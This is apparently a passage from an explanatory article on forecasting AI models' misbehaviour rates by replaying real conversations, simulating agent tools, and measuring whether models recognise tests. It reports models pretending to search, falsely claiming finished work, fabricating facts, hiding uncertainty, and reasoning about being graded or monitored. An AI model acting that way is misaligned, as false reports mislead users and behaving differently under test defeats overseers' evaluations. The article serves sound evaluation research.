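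The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the rate in use was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast could have been too low either because people asked GPT-5.4 different things from what they had asked GPT-5.2, or because the simulation differed from the real ChatGPT.

Williams and colleagues separated the effect of the simulation from the effect of changed requests by having GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations. Because these conversations contained the requests GPT-5.4 had received in use, any remaining gap between the simulated and real error rates had to come from the simulation. To measure the effect of changed requests, they compared these replies with the ones GPT-5.4 generated in GPT-5.2's conversations.

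The simulation caused most of the largest errors, including this one. If it had matched ChatGPT perfectly, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed. It makes sense that pretended searches would suffer most, since they depend on how the model's browser tool is set up.

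This result is encouraging because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what people will ask. But the result applies to releases a few months apart within one family of models. A new model that accepts much longer inputs or comes with new tools could change people's requests far more.

The rates also varied from week to week within a single release, typically by more than they changed from one release to the next. Updates to ChatGPT's system prompt may explain some of this variation. Using only the latest conversations might improve the forecasts, but even a forecast that was perfect for one week could be wrong a month later.

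Williams and colleagues say the audit for new misbehaviours would have found GPT-5.1's pretended searches before its release. But they ran the audit after the release, when they already knew about the problem, and pretended searches were the most common misbehaviour in any of the releases they studied. A rarer misbehaviour would be harder to find, and OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages.

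OpenAI now uses the method routinely, but as of July 2026, GPT-5.4 was the only release for which researchers had fixed forecasts without seeing the outcomes and then checked them. The company couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared the model's simulated replies with those of GPT-5.5, so that faults in the simulation would partly cancel out. It forecast about 30% fewer false claims of finished work and found no pretended searches. It also forecast an increase in fabricated facts, but played this down, partly because the grader for that category is less precise than the others.

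### Simulating the tools

Agents are harder to replay than chats. An agent may call hundreds of tools, and the files and websites it used may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used coding agents. The simulating model could see the original session, run commands on a copy of the code from that time, look up the results of similar past calls, and read from network services without changing anything.

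To measure realism, researchers showed a model one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. When the simulation used none of these aids, the model picked the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. When it used all of them, the model did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Access to the original session matters particularly for factual reliability, because it lets the simulation expose the new model to the same tool failures, such as a brief service outage. Unlike injected faults, these failures occur at their natural rate. Replay works less well when the new model makes tool calls that the old one never made.

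Simulated sessions have been less realistic for newer models. In a similar test of GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 internal coding tasks, a judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 42.6% of the time. OpenAI flagged minor misbehaviour, including overstated confidence and false claims of success, in 13.6% of Astra's sessions and 19.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The company treats these results mainly as evidence about its own internal use, because its engineers' work differs from its customers'.

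### Can models tell that they are being tested?

A test may give the wrong error rate if a model behaves differently when it recognises the test. Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of the model's work came from real use or a test. The copy classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use and 5.1% of those from replayed conversations.

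It seemed to rely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

This shows that GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked, but not that it thinks about being tested while answering, or that its answers change. It reasoned about how it was being graded or monitored in 1.5% of its responses on a mathematics competition and 0.8% on a private set of questions from OpenAI. A monitoring model rated the effect of this reasoning on GPT-5.2's decisions below 1 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with about 51 and 73 on two groups of tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

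Recognising a test can't give a model a fact it hasn't learned, but it could affect whether the model guesses or abstains, and how carefully it checks an answer. If a test appears to count only correct answers, a model may guess more often, which would make its error rate higher in the test than in use. The low ratings suggest that such effects are small, but neither set of questions is a standard test of factual recall, and the monitor could detect only influences that appeared in the model's written reasoning.

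Replayed conversations avoid most of the obvious signs of a test, but that may not last. In the test on coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of simulated sessions, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. The original sessions came from a mixture of models, so the last figure isn't directly comparable. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, about the same difference as before the exclusion.

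### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to publish their chats in return for free access to older models. With 100,000 of these chats, the average forecast for three GPT-5 models was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. Using WildChat, the researchers correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

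Sheahan and Carroll extended this to five models. For each kind of misbehaviour, they ranked the models by their rate in WildChat and by their rate in real use. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5.1's rate of pretended searches was similar in WildChat and in real use, although the original WildChat chats came from models that didn't have this fault.

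The method's errors were about 37 times as large in six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents as in the other categories. The six include fabricated facts, false statements about tools, concealed uncertainty and pretended searches, which makes them the closest to factual reliability. The 37-fold difference is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 that they report for all eight forms of deception and similar misbehaviour, since six of those eight are the agent-related categories. A few rates close to zero may have inflated that difference. It is still plausible that WildChat works badly for these categories, because about two thirds of the sampled chats had no more than two user messages and few resembled an agent's work.

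Outside researchers also usually can't read a model's full reasoning, which the grader used to detect deception. Without that reasoning, the average error rose from 3.6 to 4.0. The forecasts for concealed uncertainty got about three times worse, probably because the final answer may not show the model's doubts.

### What a forecast of factual errors would need

OpenAI says replayed conversations could be used to forecast any property of a model in use, which would include its rate of factual errors. But the factuality section of its GPT-5.6 card covers only conversations that users flagged for errors, not ordinary use.

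Factual errors are much more common than the misbehaviours in the study, so sample size wouldn't be the main obstacle. If 5% of replies contained a major error, 10,000 replies would be enough to estimate that rate to within about 0.4 percentage points. Grading the replies would be harder, since human reviewers agreed with OpenAI's earlier fact-checking model on only 75% of claims. The simulation would also need a realistic search tool.

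A company that already runs a chatbot could estimate a new model's error rate by replaying past conversations through it before switching. These conversations would include the company's system prompt, its customers' documents and its usual tool failures, each about as often as they occur in use. The company would need to have saved the original tool results, because a tool that returned half the data in the original conversation might return all of it during the replay.
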